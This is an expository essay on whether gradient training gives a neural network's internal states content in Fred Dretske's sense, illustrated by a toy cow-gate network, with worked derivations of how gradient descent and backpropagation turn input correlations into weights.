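# Gradient training as a structuring cause of content in neural networks

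## The question: what content could explain in a network that runs on numbers

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. Engineers choose a task and collect examples, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the numbers inside the network until its results are right. Researchers often describe a trained network's internal states as being about things. They might say that one unit detects edges in a picture, or that a pattern across many units stands for the position on a game board. In philosophy, a state's content is what the state is about. Philosophers have argued for decades over how a physical state could have content and whether that content affects what the state does.

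The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave one of the best-known replies, chiefly in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He argued, roughly, that through learning, a state inside an animal can come to control a movement because of what that state indicated about the animal's surroundings. What the state indicated during learning therefore helps explain why the animal behaves as it does now. Neural networks also learn, by a method called gradient descent, which raises the question of whether Dretske's explanation applies to them.

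### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a farmer wants a gate that opens for cows and stays shut for horses. A camera above the gate supplies two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, x₁, is high when there is a horn-shaped outline over the animal's head, and the second, x₂, is high when there is loose hair along its neck. These are the inputs. Between them and the output sits a single unit, and the value this unit takes for a given animal, h, is its activation:

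h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

y = v × h

The numbers w₁, w₂ and v are weights, one on each connection. The output is y, and a motor opens the gate when y is above 0.5.

The weights w₁, w₂ and v start at arbitrary values, say 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. When a cow arrives, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, so the activation is 0.2, the output is 0.1, and the gate stays shut. But the farmer has labelled this picture as a cow, so the right output was 1. The loss measures the error, here as the square of the difference, which is 0.9² = 0.81. Gradient descent then changes the weights a little, in the direction that most reduces the loss. One small step raises w₁ to 0.29 and v to 0.536. It doesn't change w₂, which had no effect on the output because x₂ was 0. The same picture now gives an output of about 0.16 and a loss of about 0.71. A horse, for which the right output is 0, lowers w₂ instead. After many rounds of cows and horses,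 the weights settle near 1, 0 and 1, and the farmer stops the training. From then on, the weights stay fixed while the activation changes with every animal.

Practical networks are larger and more complex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes one that sorts photographs of faces into male and female, with an input unit for the brightness of each pixel and two output units. Its units also apply a nonlinear function to their sums, for instance by setting the result to zero below some threshold. A large language model splits text into tokens (words and pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training makes the token that really came next more probable. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. GPT-3, an early model of this kind, already had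 more than a hundred billion adjustable numbers (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*).

### Content and the possibility of error

In the farmer's gate, a high h goes with cows. Is h therefore about cows?

The vehicle is the state that would carry the content, here the number h or the voltage in a chip that stores it. The content is what the vehicle is about, or what it presents as being the case, and it must be capable of being wrong. A vehicle that presents a cow when there is no cow misrepresents. Dretske put great weight on this. Egan's *How to think about mental content* quotes his claim that it is "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong" that gives a system something close to meaning when it gets things right.

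Correlation does not supply that power. Smoke in a forest correlates with fire, and rings in a tree stump correlate with years of growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this natural meaning. Natural meaning cannot be false, because if smoke means fire in this sense, there is a fire. Under Dretske's definition, which Rupert sets out in *Representation and Mental Representation*, a state carries the information that a condition holds only if the probability of the condition, given the state, is exactly one. If a person's "cow" state sometimes occurs in response to horses, it carries the information "cow or horse", so responding to a horse is not a mistake.

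When a goat comes up to the gate, its horns set x₁ to 1, h goes to about 1, and the gate opens. Correlation gives no grounds for calling this an error. If h is about whatever it correlates with, it is about cows-or-goats, and its activation was correct. Loosening the standard from certainty to high probability doesn't help much. Suppose that of a hundred openings, 95 follow a cow, 99 follow some horned animal, and all hundred follow a horn-shaped outline in the picture. If the strongest correlation fixes the content, then h is about outlines and is practically never wrong. If a weaker correlation fixes it, something other than strength must determine which one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, from a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor, and according to the encyclopedia, no solution is generally accepted.

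*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists three tests for calling a pattern of activations a representation of some property: the pattern correlates with the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. The paper interprets the last test as the possibility of intervening on the pattern. If an experimenter sets h to 1 while a horse stands at the gate, the gate will open. This shows that h controls the gate, but h falsely represents a cow as present only if h was already about cows.

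Coelho Mollo and Millière use history to fill the gap. Their example is a group of neurons in the visual part of the brain that respond to edges. Natural selection favoured these neurons because their firing correlated with real edges, so detecting edges became their function, what they are supposed to do. For them to be wrong is to fail at that function, as they do when they fire with no edge present. Much of the dispute is over whether training can give h a function, as evolution did for the neurons.

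### The soprano and the arithmetic

Once training is over, anyone with a pencil can use the camera's two numbers and the three weights to work out whether the gate will open. The word "cow" doesn't appear in the calculation, and a visitor who believed that h stood for rain would get the same answer as the farmer. With a hundred billion weights, the calculation would take longer, but it would still consist of multiplication, addition and a simple nonlinear function at each unit. If the activations and weights are enough to compute every output, what is left for content to explain?

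Dretske illustrates the difficulty with a soprano who sings a plea at the top of her range and shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the pitch and loudness of the sound break the glass, and nonsense syllables on the same note would have broken it too. A state can therefore have content, and cause something, without causing it because of the content. Rupert adds a worry about distance, since what a state is about may be far away from it, while causes normally act on what is next to them. The cow is in the yard, but the motor responds to a voltage in its own circuit. In Rupert's phrase, the physical properties "screen off" the relation to the thing represented, meaning that once they are settled, the relation makes no further difference to what happens next.

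This puzzle is older than neural networks, and it applies to people as well as machines. An earlier tradition in philosophy treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols by their form, as a computer handles lines of code. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* quotes John Haugeland's motto for this view, that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. Dretske once argued that people can respond to the meaning of a symbol, whereas machines respond only to the symbol. Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* replies that merely having a meaning cannot be one of a symbol's causal properties, even for people. If Beckermann is right, running on arithmetic does not put a network at a disadvantage to a brain, because neurons fire according to their chemistry, which does not involve what they represent either.

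What "explain" should mean is debatable. Dretske required causal relevance and held that any theory of meaning without it "can be rejected at the outset". *Dretske and the causality of reasons* disputes this with an example. A man on his way to see a friend posts a letter because his wife asks him to as he leaves. The fact that he was going out anyway helps make sense of his posting it, but it is not the cause in Dretske's sense. Someone could similarly hold that content makes a network's outputs intelligible without causing them, which is a much weaker claim than Dretske wanted.

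Networks differ from classical programs in where their wiring comes from. In the classical programs, a person chose the symbols and decided what each would stand for. Terry Winograd, for example, wrote the meanings of "red" and "block" into SHRDLU, his 1968 program that moved virtual blocks in response to typed commands. Nobody wrote down what h stands for. The arithmetic completely explains why the gate opened just now. But when we ask why a horned outline opens it and a loose mane doesn't, the arithmetic only leads us back to the weights, and we have to look at the training to explain those.

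### Two answers

A learning-history account takes that route, holding that h controls the gate because, during training, the value it passed on was high when cows were there. That history gave h the function of indicating cows, so its response to the goat counts as a mistake, and the content explains why the gate now opens for the animals it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a version of this account for language models. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for a model trained on text to avoid being stuck on what they call a "carousel of numbers", where each vector leads only to more vectors. The model's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Text can provide the relations indirectly, because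 people who live in the world wrote it.

In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière locate the history of selection mostly in the further training that makes chatbots helpful and accurate, since accuracy depends on how the world is. They are more tentative about text prediction alone, and they say that content in this sense does not imply understanding or a mind. A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers tune an ordinary feedback controller, such as one that holds an oven at a set temperature, for the same reason, and asked what the difference is. One could accept that the controller has a little content too. Rupert would call a state a mental representation only if it also helped to produce intelligent behaviour inside a system with distinctively cognitive processes. One of Rupert's examples of such a process is backpropagation, the usual way of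 working out the weight changes in a network. A language model might therefore qualify, though the farmer's gate presumably would not.

The rival answer only describes the statistics of the trained network: which activations go with which features, which inputs produce similar patterns, and how the output changes when someone alters a value. Researchers often match activations to features with probes, small classifiers trained to read a feature off a network's activations. For h, the description would list the 95, 99 and 100 openings in a hundred and add that h drives the motor. On this view there is nothing more to find out. The description does not settle whether the goat was an error, but a defender can accept that and say only that the farmer wanted cows and got a goat.

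The austere view preserves some of the ordinary talk of "representations", but it can't give them a definite content. Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the existing conceptions into three levels: representations as information, as usable, and as used. Statistics cover the first two well, and experiments that alter activations address the third. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept engineers' use of the word for any internal encoding, but object to inferring what two models represent from the fact that they organise their inputs alike. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for the same caution: models with different architectures can share a geometry of internal states while being sensitive to different properties of the input.

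### Four claims in the learning-history account

The learning-history account runs together several things that can come apart. Spelled out, it makes four claims.

1. Training causes the wiring.
2. Correlations with features of the world drive the training.
3. A history of this kind gives the network's states functions, and so content.
4. That content explains the outputs.

Each claim depends on the ones above it, but a person can accept the earlier claims without the later ones. Someone who thinks there is nothing beyond the statistics can accept the first two.

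Few dispute that training causes the wiring, though it is not the only cause. With different starting weights, the gate's numbers could have ended up near 2, 0 and ½, and it would still open for exactly the same animals. The examples determined what the network does, but how it does it also depended on the starting weights.

The weight on horns rose because x₁ was high when the label was 1. Cows affected the weight only because the camera and the farmer's labelling connected those numbers to animals. If the farmer had labelled half the pictures wrongly, gradient descent would have followed the labels. In a language model the connection to the world is even less direct, since it runs through the people who wrote the text.

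To explain how weights get functions, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) offers an analogy with natural selection. On this view, training is a form of artificial selection, and a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. If that is correct, the gate's weights have the function of keeping the loss down, but this doesn't settle whether h has the function of indicating cows, horns, or whatever the farmer labels 1. If every cow in the training pictures had horns and no horse did, the pictures don't determine which of these h indicates.

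Even if h does mean "cow", that meaning may not explain what the network does, just as the meaning of a soprano's words doesn't explain why her singing shatters glass. The cows at the gate during training help to explain why w₁ is near 1. A sceptic can accept that history, and even that it gave h a content, but still hold that the explanation lies in the past correlations and that "h means cow" is a convenient label for them.

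## Structuring causes and Dretske's account of learned content

A household thermostat turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses this example to explain the distinction on which Dretske built his account. The heater came on this evening because the house got cold. But the cold doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. It does so because somebody connected it to the heater, perhaps years ago, and they could have connected it to something else.

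Dretske called the drop in temperature a triggering cause, meaning one that sets off an effect on one occasion in a system already arranged to allow it. He called the installer's work a structuring cause, meaning one that produced that arrangement. Ludwig points out that both cause the heater to come on, and that whether a cause counts as structuring depends on which effect we are asking about. For example, tightening the last screw triggered the connection between thermostat and heater, and was a structuring cause only of what the thermostat did afterwards.

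Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe a more unusual case, in which a thermostat controls a friend's garage door. As the day gets warmer, a metal strip in the thermostat bends, closes a circuit and starts the motor that opens the door. An engineer could describe every physical detail of this process without explaining why the thermostat controls the door. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out, or perhaps somebody wired it up as a joke. The strip and the motor would work the same way in each case.

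Dretske kept the distinction in later work. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he used the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. He also wrote a short chapter on the subject, *Triggering and Structuring Causes* (2010).

### Behaviour as a process

The distinction bears on content because of Dretske's unusual view of behaviour. If an experimenter uses a rat's paw to push a lever, the paw moves, but the rat has not pressed the lever. For the rat to press it, something inside the rat must move the paw. Dretske therefore identified behaviour with the whole process in which an inner state C causes a bodily movement M, and not just with the movement at the end.

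Someone who asks why the rat pressed the lever may want to know what triggered the internal state C and how C moved the paw. Neuroscience can answer that by tracing the process from the light on the retina to the muscles in the leg. The person may also want to know why C causes this movement and not another, which Dretske thought content could help explain. He conceded that C moves the paw through its physical properties, not its meaning, just as a soprano's singing breaks a glass through its sound, not the meaning of the words. But what C indicated in the past could still explain why C has this effect in this rat.

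### From indicator to representation

Dretske started from indication, in the strict sense already described. C indicates F when the probability of F, given C, is one:

P(F | C) = 1

This probability is relative to the laws of nature and to local conditions. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, repeats Dretske's example of a doorbell. In Dretske's neighbourhood the bell would not ring unless someone were at the door, so the ringing indicates a visitor. An identical bell would not indicate a visitor in a neighbourhood where animals regularly press the buttons. Indication is also common, and one state usually indicates many things. An unusually wide ring in a tree trunk can indicate a year of vigorous growth and, in a dry region, a year of heavy rain.

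Now put the rat in a box with a light and a lever, where pressing the lever produces food only while the light is on. Some state C in the rat's brain already indicates the light, but at first it has no influence on the paws. The rat wanders about and occasionally hits the lever. When the light happens to be on, food arrives, and the link between C and pressing gets stronger. The rat has other indicators too, for instance of sounds, but the food doesn't depend on sounds, so they gain no control over the lever. Eventually the rat presses whenever the light comes on. Dretske's term for what has happened to C is recruitment: C became a cause of pressing because it indicated the light. (He had a parallel account of desire. The rat's wanting food is, roughly, its tendency to build such links when food follows a movement.)

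Lockery and Stich checked this sketch against what biologists knew about learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Separate sensory neurons respond to touch on different parts of the siphon, and they all connect to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. When experimenters paired the activity of one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, that neuron came to produce a stronger withdrawal, while an unpaired neuron did not. The learning strengthened an existing connection, whereas Dretske's thermostat example suggests that learning adds a new wire. Lockery and Stich think this difference doesn't harm the theory, because what each neuron indicates still explains which connection gets stronger. The slug is closer than the thermostat to the farmer's gate, where all the connections existed from the start and training changed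 only their weights.

Before the training, C indicated the light, as a wide tree ring indicates rain, but it did not have the function of doing so. C acquires the function of indicating F once learning has recruited it because it indicates F. According to Dretske, C then represents F and is a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one. He wrote that beliefs are "precisely those internal structures that have acquired control over output" because of what they indicate when they work properly. C therefore acquires its content and its control over output at the same time.

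On Dretske's account, a state can be in error because it has a function that it can fail to perform. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, illustrates this with a cat called Zoey. As a kitten, Zoey found food whenever she went to her dish after hearing it being filled, and now she runs to it when she hears that sound. If marbles poured into the dish set off the same inner state, the state misrepresents, because its function is to indicate that food is being poured. An indicator that had never been recruited would have no such function, so it could not be wrong about the marbles.

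### Cows, horses and the milking stool

But the marbles raise the disjunction problem again. By the strict definition, Zoey's state indicates food-or-marbles, so why should its function be to indicate only one of them? Rupert works through this problem using an example about cows and horses, and some invented numbers make the steps easier to follow.

A new farmhand has an inner state C that occurs on a hundred mornings. On ninety of them there is a cow in the barn, and on ten there is a horse that looks like a cow in the bad light. So P(cow | C) is 0.9, and only P(cow or horse | C) is 1. At first, when C occurs, the farmhand sometimes fetches a milking stool, sometimes a saddle, and sometimes nothing. Fetching the stool leads to milk if the animal is a cow and to nothing useful if it is a horse. After a while, C reliably causes the farmhand to fetch the stool.

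C indicates "cow or horse", but the animal each morning was one or the other, and every reward that tied C to fetching the stool came on a morning with a cow. Rupert argues that reinforcement consists of such particular events, so one can ask of each whether the action succeeded because of a cow or because of a horse. Here it was always because of a cow, so C acquires the function of indicating cows, even though it still responds to horses. The next time a horse activates C and the farmhand fetches the stool, C misrepresents the horse as a cow.

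C gets its content from co-instantiation, that is, from occurring together with cows on the mornings that brought a reward. Probabilities over all hundred mornings could not have determined that content. The most attractive part of the theory is that it assigns a definite content to a state whose correlations leave the content open.

Dretske's appeal to learning excludes horses from what C represents, but it may make the content too specific. Some of the cows will have been dry and, like the horses, brought no milk, so by the same reasoning C should represent only cows with milk. Lockery and Stich make this objection with a rat that gets food on only some of its presses while the light is on. Only the rewarded flashes built the link, but the rat can't tell them from the others, and it seems much more natural to say that it learned about the light. If we widen the content to include everything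 that sets off C, it includes horses again and C is never wrong.

### Would a different content have made a difference?

The soprano's words could have meant something else without making any difference to the glass. Litch, in *Identity Conditions for Indicator State Types within Dretske's Theory of Psychological Content*, argues that learned content does make a difference to behavior. Had C meant something else, because it indicated some other condition, the animal would probably have received different reinforcement. Its nervous system would then have changed differently, and C would probably not cause the movement it now causes. If the farmhand's C had indicated horses, fetching the stool would not have been rewarded, and C might now lead the farmhand to fetch the saddle.

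Litch treats this kind of dependence as necessary for causal efficacy, which leaves open whether it is enough. The argument requires a difference in what C indicated during learning, because if someone replaced the cows with convincing models last night, the farmhand would still fetch the stool this morning. Some critics, including Ludwig, conclude that content comes too late to explain the wiring, since C gets its content only by being wired up.

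Ludwig also doubts that the theory covers much of what beliefs do. A person who believes that someone has insulted them may return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. If learning recruited C to cause M, that history helps explain why C causes M, but not why C causes a different movement, one that was never rewarded, in a new situation. Dretske could reply that learning recruits C for a more flexible role that depends on the animal's other states. But simple reinforcement strengthens a link between a state and a movement, and Ludwig doesn't see how it could produce such a role.

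Litch favours Dretske's approach but finds a different gap in it. The theory refers to C during learning and C now, so something must make these occurrences of the same state. The exact pattern of brain activity probably differs each time an animal meets the same thing. If C is defined by raw sensory input, a cow seen from the left and a cow seen from the right produce different states, and each occurs too rarely for learning to use it. Defining C as whatever indicates cows makes the theory circular, because it was supposed to explain how a physical state comes to be about cows. The farmer's gate avoids this problem because h is always the value of the same unit. The problem could return in a large network, where a feature may correspond to a pattern across many units that varies from one input to the next.

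### Functions on loan

Dretske did not think that the metal strip in a thermostat has a content of its own, although the thermostat seems to satisfy his formula. The strip's curvature indicates the temperature, and an engineer connected the strip to the heater for that reason, so C causes M because C indicates F.

The fact that the strip indicates temperature affected the wiring only because an engineer knew it and wanted a warm house. Lockery and Stich observe that this explanation leaves the engineer's own beliefs and goals unexplained, which makes it useless for a theory of what beliefs are. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske called instruments like this Type II systems. Their parts are natural signs, but people decide what those signs have the function of indicating. In a Type III system, the functions come from the way the system itself uses its indicators. Litch concludes that a Type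 III state has a content regardless of what observers say about it. An experimenter who finds the content inconveniently specific can't make it more general by redescribing it.

What a rat learns in a box also depends a good deal on other people's purposes, since an experimenter decided that pressing would bring food when the light was on. But the experimenter didn't choose C or connect it to the paw. The farmer's gate is harder to classify, because an engineer chose the loss but nobody chose what h would respond to.

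### Why the moth doesn't qualify

Dretske set another limit, on unlearned behaviour. Some moths have ears with only one or two auditory neurons. Ratcliffe, Fullard and colleagues (2009), in *Tiger moths and the threat of bats*, explain that these ears evolved under predation by bats, and that they detect bats' echolocation calls and trigger defensive flight. The dogbane tiger moth also clicks in response to bats, and Ratcliffe and colleagues showed that the activity of a single neuron carries enough information to determine when the clicking should begin.

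In a moth, a neural state C indicates a bat and causes an evasive dive, M. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske denied that what C indicates in a given moth explains why C causes M in that moth, even though C would never have gained control of M if it hadn't correlated with bats in the past. The moth's genes wired C to M before the moth had heard anything, so C would still make it dive if C stopped correlating with bats. What C indicated in the moth's ancestors explains instead why moths with this wiring are now common. According to Dretske, what a state indicates begins to explain an individual's behaviour only with "learning whose success depends on the deployment and the use of internal indicators" (quoted by Rupert).

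The argument relies on a disputed view of natural selection. Buller, in *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, holds that selection changes how common a trait is in a population but doesn't produce the trait in any individual. Similarly, if a choir admits only people who can sing a high C, the audition explains why the choir is full of such people, but not why any one of them can sing the note. But Karen Neander has argued that selection over many generations also affects which new variants can arise, and so helps to explain what individuals are like. If she is right, the difference between the moth and the rat is smaller than Dretske thought.

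*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes another popular way of excluding the moth, which is to count a state as a representation only if it can guide behaviour independently of any specific stimulus. That would also exclude the trained rat, which presses whenever the light comes on. Dretske's criterion separates the two animals by how they came to respond as they do, however rigid their responses are now. In Rupert's summary, even an innate link meets this criterion if reinforcement maintains it.

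### Indicators that are often wrong

The farmhand's C never indicated cows in the strict sense, because P(cow | C) was only 0.9. Dretske's formula requires that learning recruit C because C indicated cows, so it is unclear how the formula could apply here.

Dretske's account of content needs both indication and function. In *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, Peter Godfrey-Smith traces the use of correlation in theories of content to ideas akin to information theory, and the use of biological function to work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s. He argued in 1992 that Dretske's attempt to combine indication and function fails, but that the failure points towards a better theory.

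A small calculation shows why strict indication is hard to reconcile with function. Suppose that an animal has a state C that occurs whenever the grass rustles, and that one rustle in ten comes from a snake and the rest from the wind. The animal loses 1 unit of energy by jumping away and 100 by staying put beside a snake. Over ten rustles, an animal that always jumps loses 10 units, while one that never jumps loses 100 on average. Learning or evolution will therefore tend to connect C to jumping, even though nine jumps in ten are false alarms. A state that occurred only when there was a snake, but missed half of them, would indicate snakes with certainty. Yet an animal that relied on it would lose 50.5 units on average over ten rustles, far more than one that relied on C. So a state can gain control of a movement because of its connection with snakes without ever indicating snakes in Dretske's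 sense.

It can also be hard to say what a state strictly indicates, as Stich shows with Dretske's own example of butterflies. Monarchs taste foul, and birds that eat them learn to avoid them. Viceroys look like monarchs but, in the example, taste fine. Where there are no viceroys, a bird's inner state can indicate monarchs, but where there are plenty, it can indicate only monarchs-or-viceroys. If viceroys gradually become rarer from one end of a region to the other, Stich finds no principled point at which the birds' inner state begins to indicate monarchs. Nothing then determines whether a bird in the middle makes a mistake when it avoids one of the rare viceroys.

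Later writers often ask for less than certainty. Lockery and Stich already explain indication as strong correlation, and Rupert also allows for a statistical version. The weakest common definition requires only that C make F more likely than it would otherwise be:

P(F | C) > P(F)

If a snake is nearby one time in a thousand overall, but one time in ten when the grass rustles, then C carries information about snakes, and learning can recruit C because it carries that information. The farmhand's C carries information about cows, and so does h in the farmer's gate, where 95 out of 100 openings followed a cow.

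As with the goat at the farmer's gate, loosening the standard does not by itself make error possible. It also adds many more candidates for what C is about, since the rustle makes wind more likely too. Dretske's followers can drop the demand for certainty, but they must then rely even more on the learning history to fix a single content.

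## How gradient descent turns correlations into weights

In Dretske's account, a reward strengthens the link between an inner state and a movement, but the account doesn't depend on the exact amount. Gradient descent changes each weight by an exact rule. For a single unit, the rule takes a few lines to derive, and it shows which correlations change a weight and when they stop changing it.

### The rule for one unit

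Take a unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so that its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each training example supplies a target t, the output that the unit should have given. Let the loss be half the squared error:

L = ½(t − y)²

(The farmer's gate used the whole square. Halving it only removes a factor of 2 from what follows.) Now raise one weight, wᵢ, by a tiny amount d. The output rises by d × xᵢ, and the loss changes by about −(t − y)xᵢ × d. So if the output was too low and the input was positive, raising the weight reduces the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to this effect, averaged over the examples:

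change in wᵢ = η × average of (t − y)xᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the engineer chooses.

The average is a correlation in a loose sense, since it is positive when the error and the input tend to have the same sign and negative when they tend to have opposite signs. But it is the input's correlation with the error left after all the weights have contributed, which can differ a great deal from its correlation with the target. The two are the same only at the start, if all the weights are zero, because the output is then zero and the error equals the target.

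### Shape and brightness

Suppose the unit must sort pictures into two equally common classes, with targets of 1 and −1. Its two inputs, a shape detector and a brightness detector, are also 1 or −1. The shape detector agrees with the target on 90% of the pictures, and the brightness detector agrees with it on all of them. The average of target times shape is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the average of target times brightness is 1. With both weights starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives the shape detector a weight of 0.08 and the brightness detector a weight of 0.10.

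At the second step the output is no longer zero. The average of error times shape is now 0.8 − 0.08 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.64. The first subtraction is for what the shape detector already contributes. The second is for the brightness detector's contribution, which counts at 0.8 because the two detectors agree on only 90% of the pictures. Further steps give these figures:

| Steps taken | Shape weight | Brightness weight | Error × shape | Error × brightness |
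|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 13 | 0.35 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| End of training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The shape detector's weight peaks at the thirteenth step. By then, the output is only 0.08 short of the target on the pictures where both detectors are right, but 0.77 short on the 10% of pictures where the shape detector is wrong. These few large errors slightly outweigh the many small ones, so the shape detector's weight begins to fall. It eventually reaches zero, because the brightness detector gets every picture right by itself and the shape detector could only make the output less accurate on some of them.

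Raw correlation therefore drives the first step but doesn't determine the final weights. Without the brightness detector, the shape detector would have ended with a weight of 0.8. If the engineer had stopped training after thirteen steps, the shape detector would have had more than a third of the total weight.

Training can similarly neglect a useful input. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units that learned to classify points on a plane. In one arrangement of the points, the network used both their horizontal and vertical positions. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Once the faster-learned feature is enough to classify an example correctly, that example adds little to the gradient, and the remaining gradient may be too small for the network to learn the other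 feature.

### What backpropagation sends back

The network in the example started with working detectors. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986) that a network like this, with no hidden units between input and output, has no internal representation and has to rely on the coding the outside world provides. The farmer's gate has a hidden unit, h, which training had to turn into a detector.

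The weight v from h to the output follows the rule already given, with h as the input. The weights w₁ and w₂ are harder, because nobody supplies a target for h. Backpropagation fills the gap by multiplying the error at the output by the weight through which h affects the output:

change in wᵢ = η × average of v(t − y)xᵢ

The signal sent back to h, v(t − y), measures how fast the loss would fall if h rose. For the first cow, the error was 0.9 and v was 0.5, so the signal was 0.45 and w₁ went up. If v had started at −0.5, the signal would have been negative and w₁ would have gone down.

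In larger networks, a hidden unit that feeds several others receives the sum of their error signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight. If the unit applies a nonlinear function, backpropagation also multiplies by the slope of that function. When a unit's threshold has set its output to zero, the slope is zero and the unit receives no signal from that example. The calculation then moves back another layer. Rumelhart et al. (1986) write in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* that the ability to create useful new features distinguishes this method from earlier, simpler ones.

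### Why strong correlations come first

With many hidden units, the weights affect one another's changes, and the equations are usually too hard to solve. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved them for networks whose units only multiply and add. Adding layers to such a network doesn't let it compute anything new, but it does change how the network learns. Let W₁ be the table of weights from the inputs to the hidden units, and W₂ the table from the hidden units to the outputs. If each step is small, the weights change at these rates:

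τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁D)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁D)W₁ᵀ

C contains the average product of each target with each input, and D contains the average product of each pair of inputs. The constant τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped. As in the single unit's rule, the bracketed term is the raw correlation minus the part the network already accounts for.

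Saxe and his co-authors then assumed that the inputs do not correlate with one another. This let them split C into independent modes, each of which links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, give the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates the animals from the plants. Weaker modes separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. Each mode has a strength s, which measures how much of the data it accounts for. If a is the weight from the mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to its output pattern, then

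τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight grows in proportion to the other. While both are tiny almost nothing happens, then they rise quickly, and they level off as their product approaches s. If the product starts at a small value ε, the time it takes to come within ε of s is about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Because the logarithm changes slowly, the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the mode's strength. When ε is 0.001, a mode of strength 2 takes 3.8τ and a mode of strength 0.5 takes 12.4τ. In a network with only one layer of weights, the formula is τ ln(s/ε), which gives 7.6τ and 6.2τ, so the stronger mode is not learned sooner. The order of learning therefore depends on the extra layer as well as on the data.

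This order can produce temporary mistakes. Although no example pairs the salmon with flying, the network's output for "can fly" rises partway through training when the input is the salmon, then falls again. This happens because the network learns the difference between animals and plants before the difference between birds and fish. Until it learns the second difference, training on the canary's properties also raises those outputs for the salmon. A correlation across the whole set of examples can thus change the response to an item even when every example of that item contradicts the change.

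The data only partly determine the hidden layer. If it has fewer units than there are modes, the network learns only the strongest modes, however long it trains. The solution also doesn't fix the rotation of the hidden states, which depends on the starting weights. The data therefore explain why the hidden layer separates animals from plants, but not why any particular unit contributes to that separation.

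This analysis may carry over only partly to practical networks. A nonlinear network that Saxe and colleagues trained on one of these tasks followed similar curves, though they expected this to depend on the task. The assumption that inputs are uncorrelated also often fails, as it does for the shape and brightness detectors. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) allowed for structure in the inputs, using pictures that varied in shape and colour. They asked whether the direction in the hidden layer that separates squares from circles is the same for red pictures as for blue ones. In linear networks, the answer at the end of training depends equally on the structure of the inputs and of the targets. In networks that set negative values to zero, as many practical ones do, it depends more on the inputs. Some distinctions in a hidden layer may therefore reflect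 which inputs resemble each other, whether or not they help with the task.

### Word vectors from word counts

Text is a good test of these ideas because researchers can count its correlations. The program word2vec gives each word a vector and trains the vectors so that words that often appear near each other have similar ones. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified its loss enough to solve for the whole course of training. In their version, training fits the product of the vectors for words i and j to the number

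Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. M is 0 if they occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

From very small starting weights, the vectors pick up the main patterns in M one at a time, strongest first. Each pattern again takes a time inversely proportional to its strength, up to a logarithmic factor. Karkada and his co-authors trained such vectors on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, and the first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. The simplified model completed 65.1% of a standard set of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Vectors they calculated directly from M, without gradient descent, completed 66.3%. For these models, then, the word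 counts nearly determine what training produces.

The order of learning is less certain. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that a comparable model trained with a suitably weighted squared loss learns all the patterns at the same time. An engineer who chooses the loss also has some influence over which correlations the model learns first.

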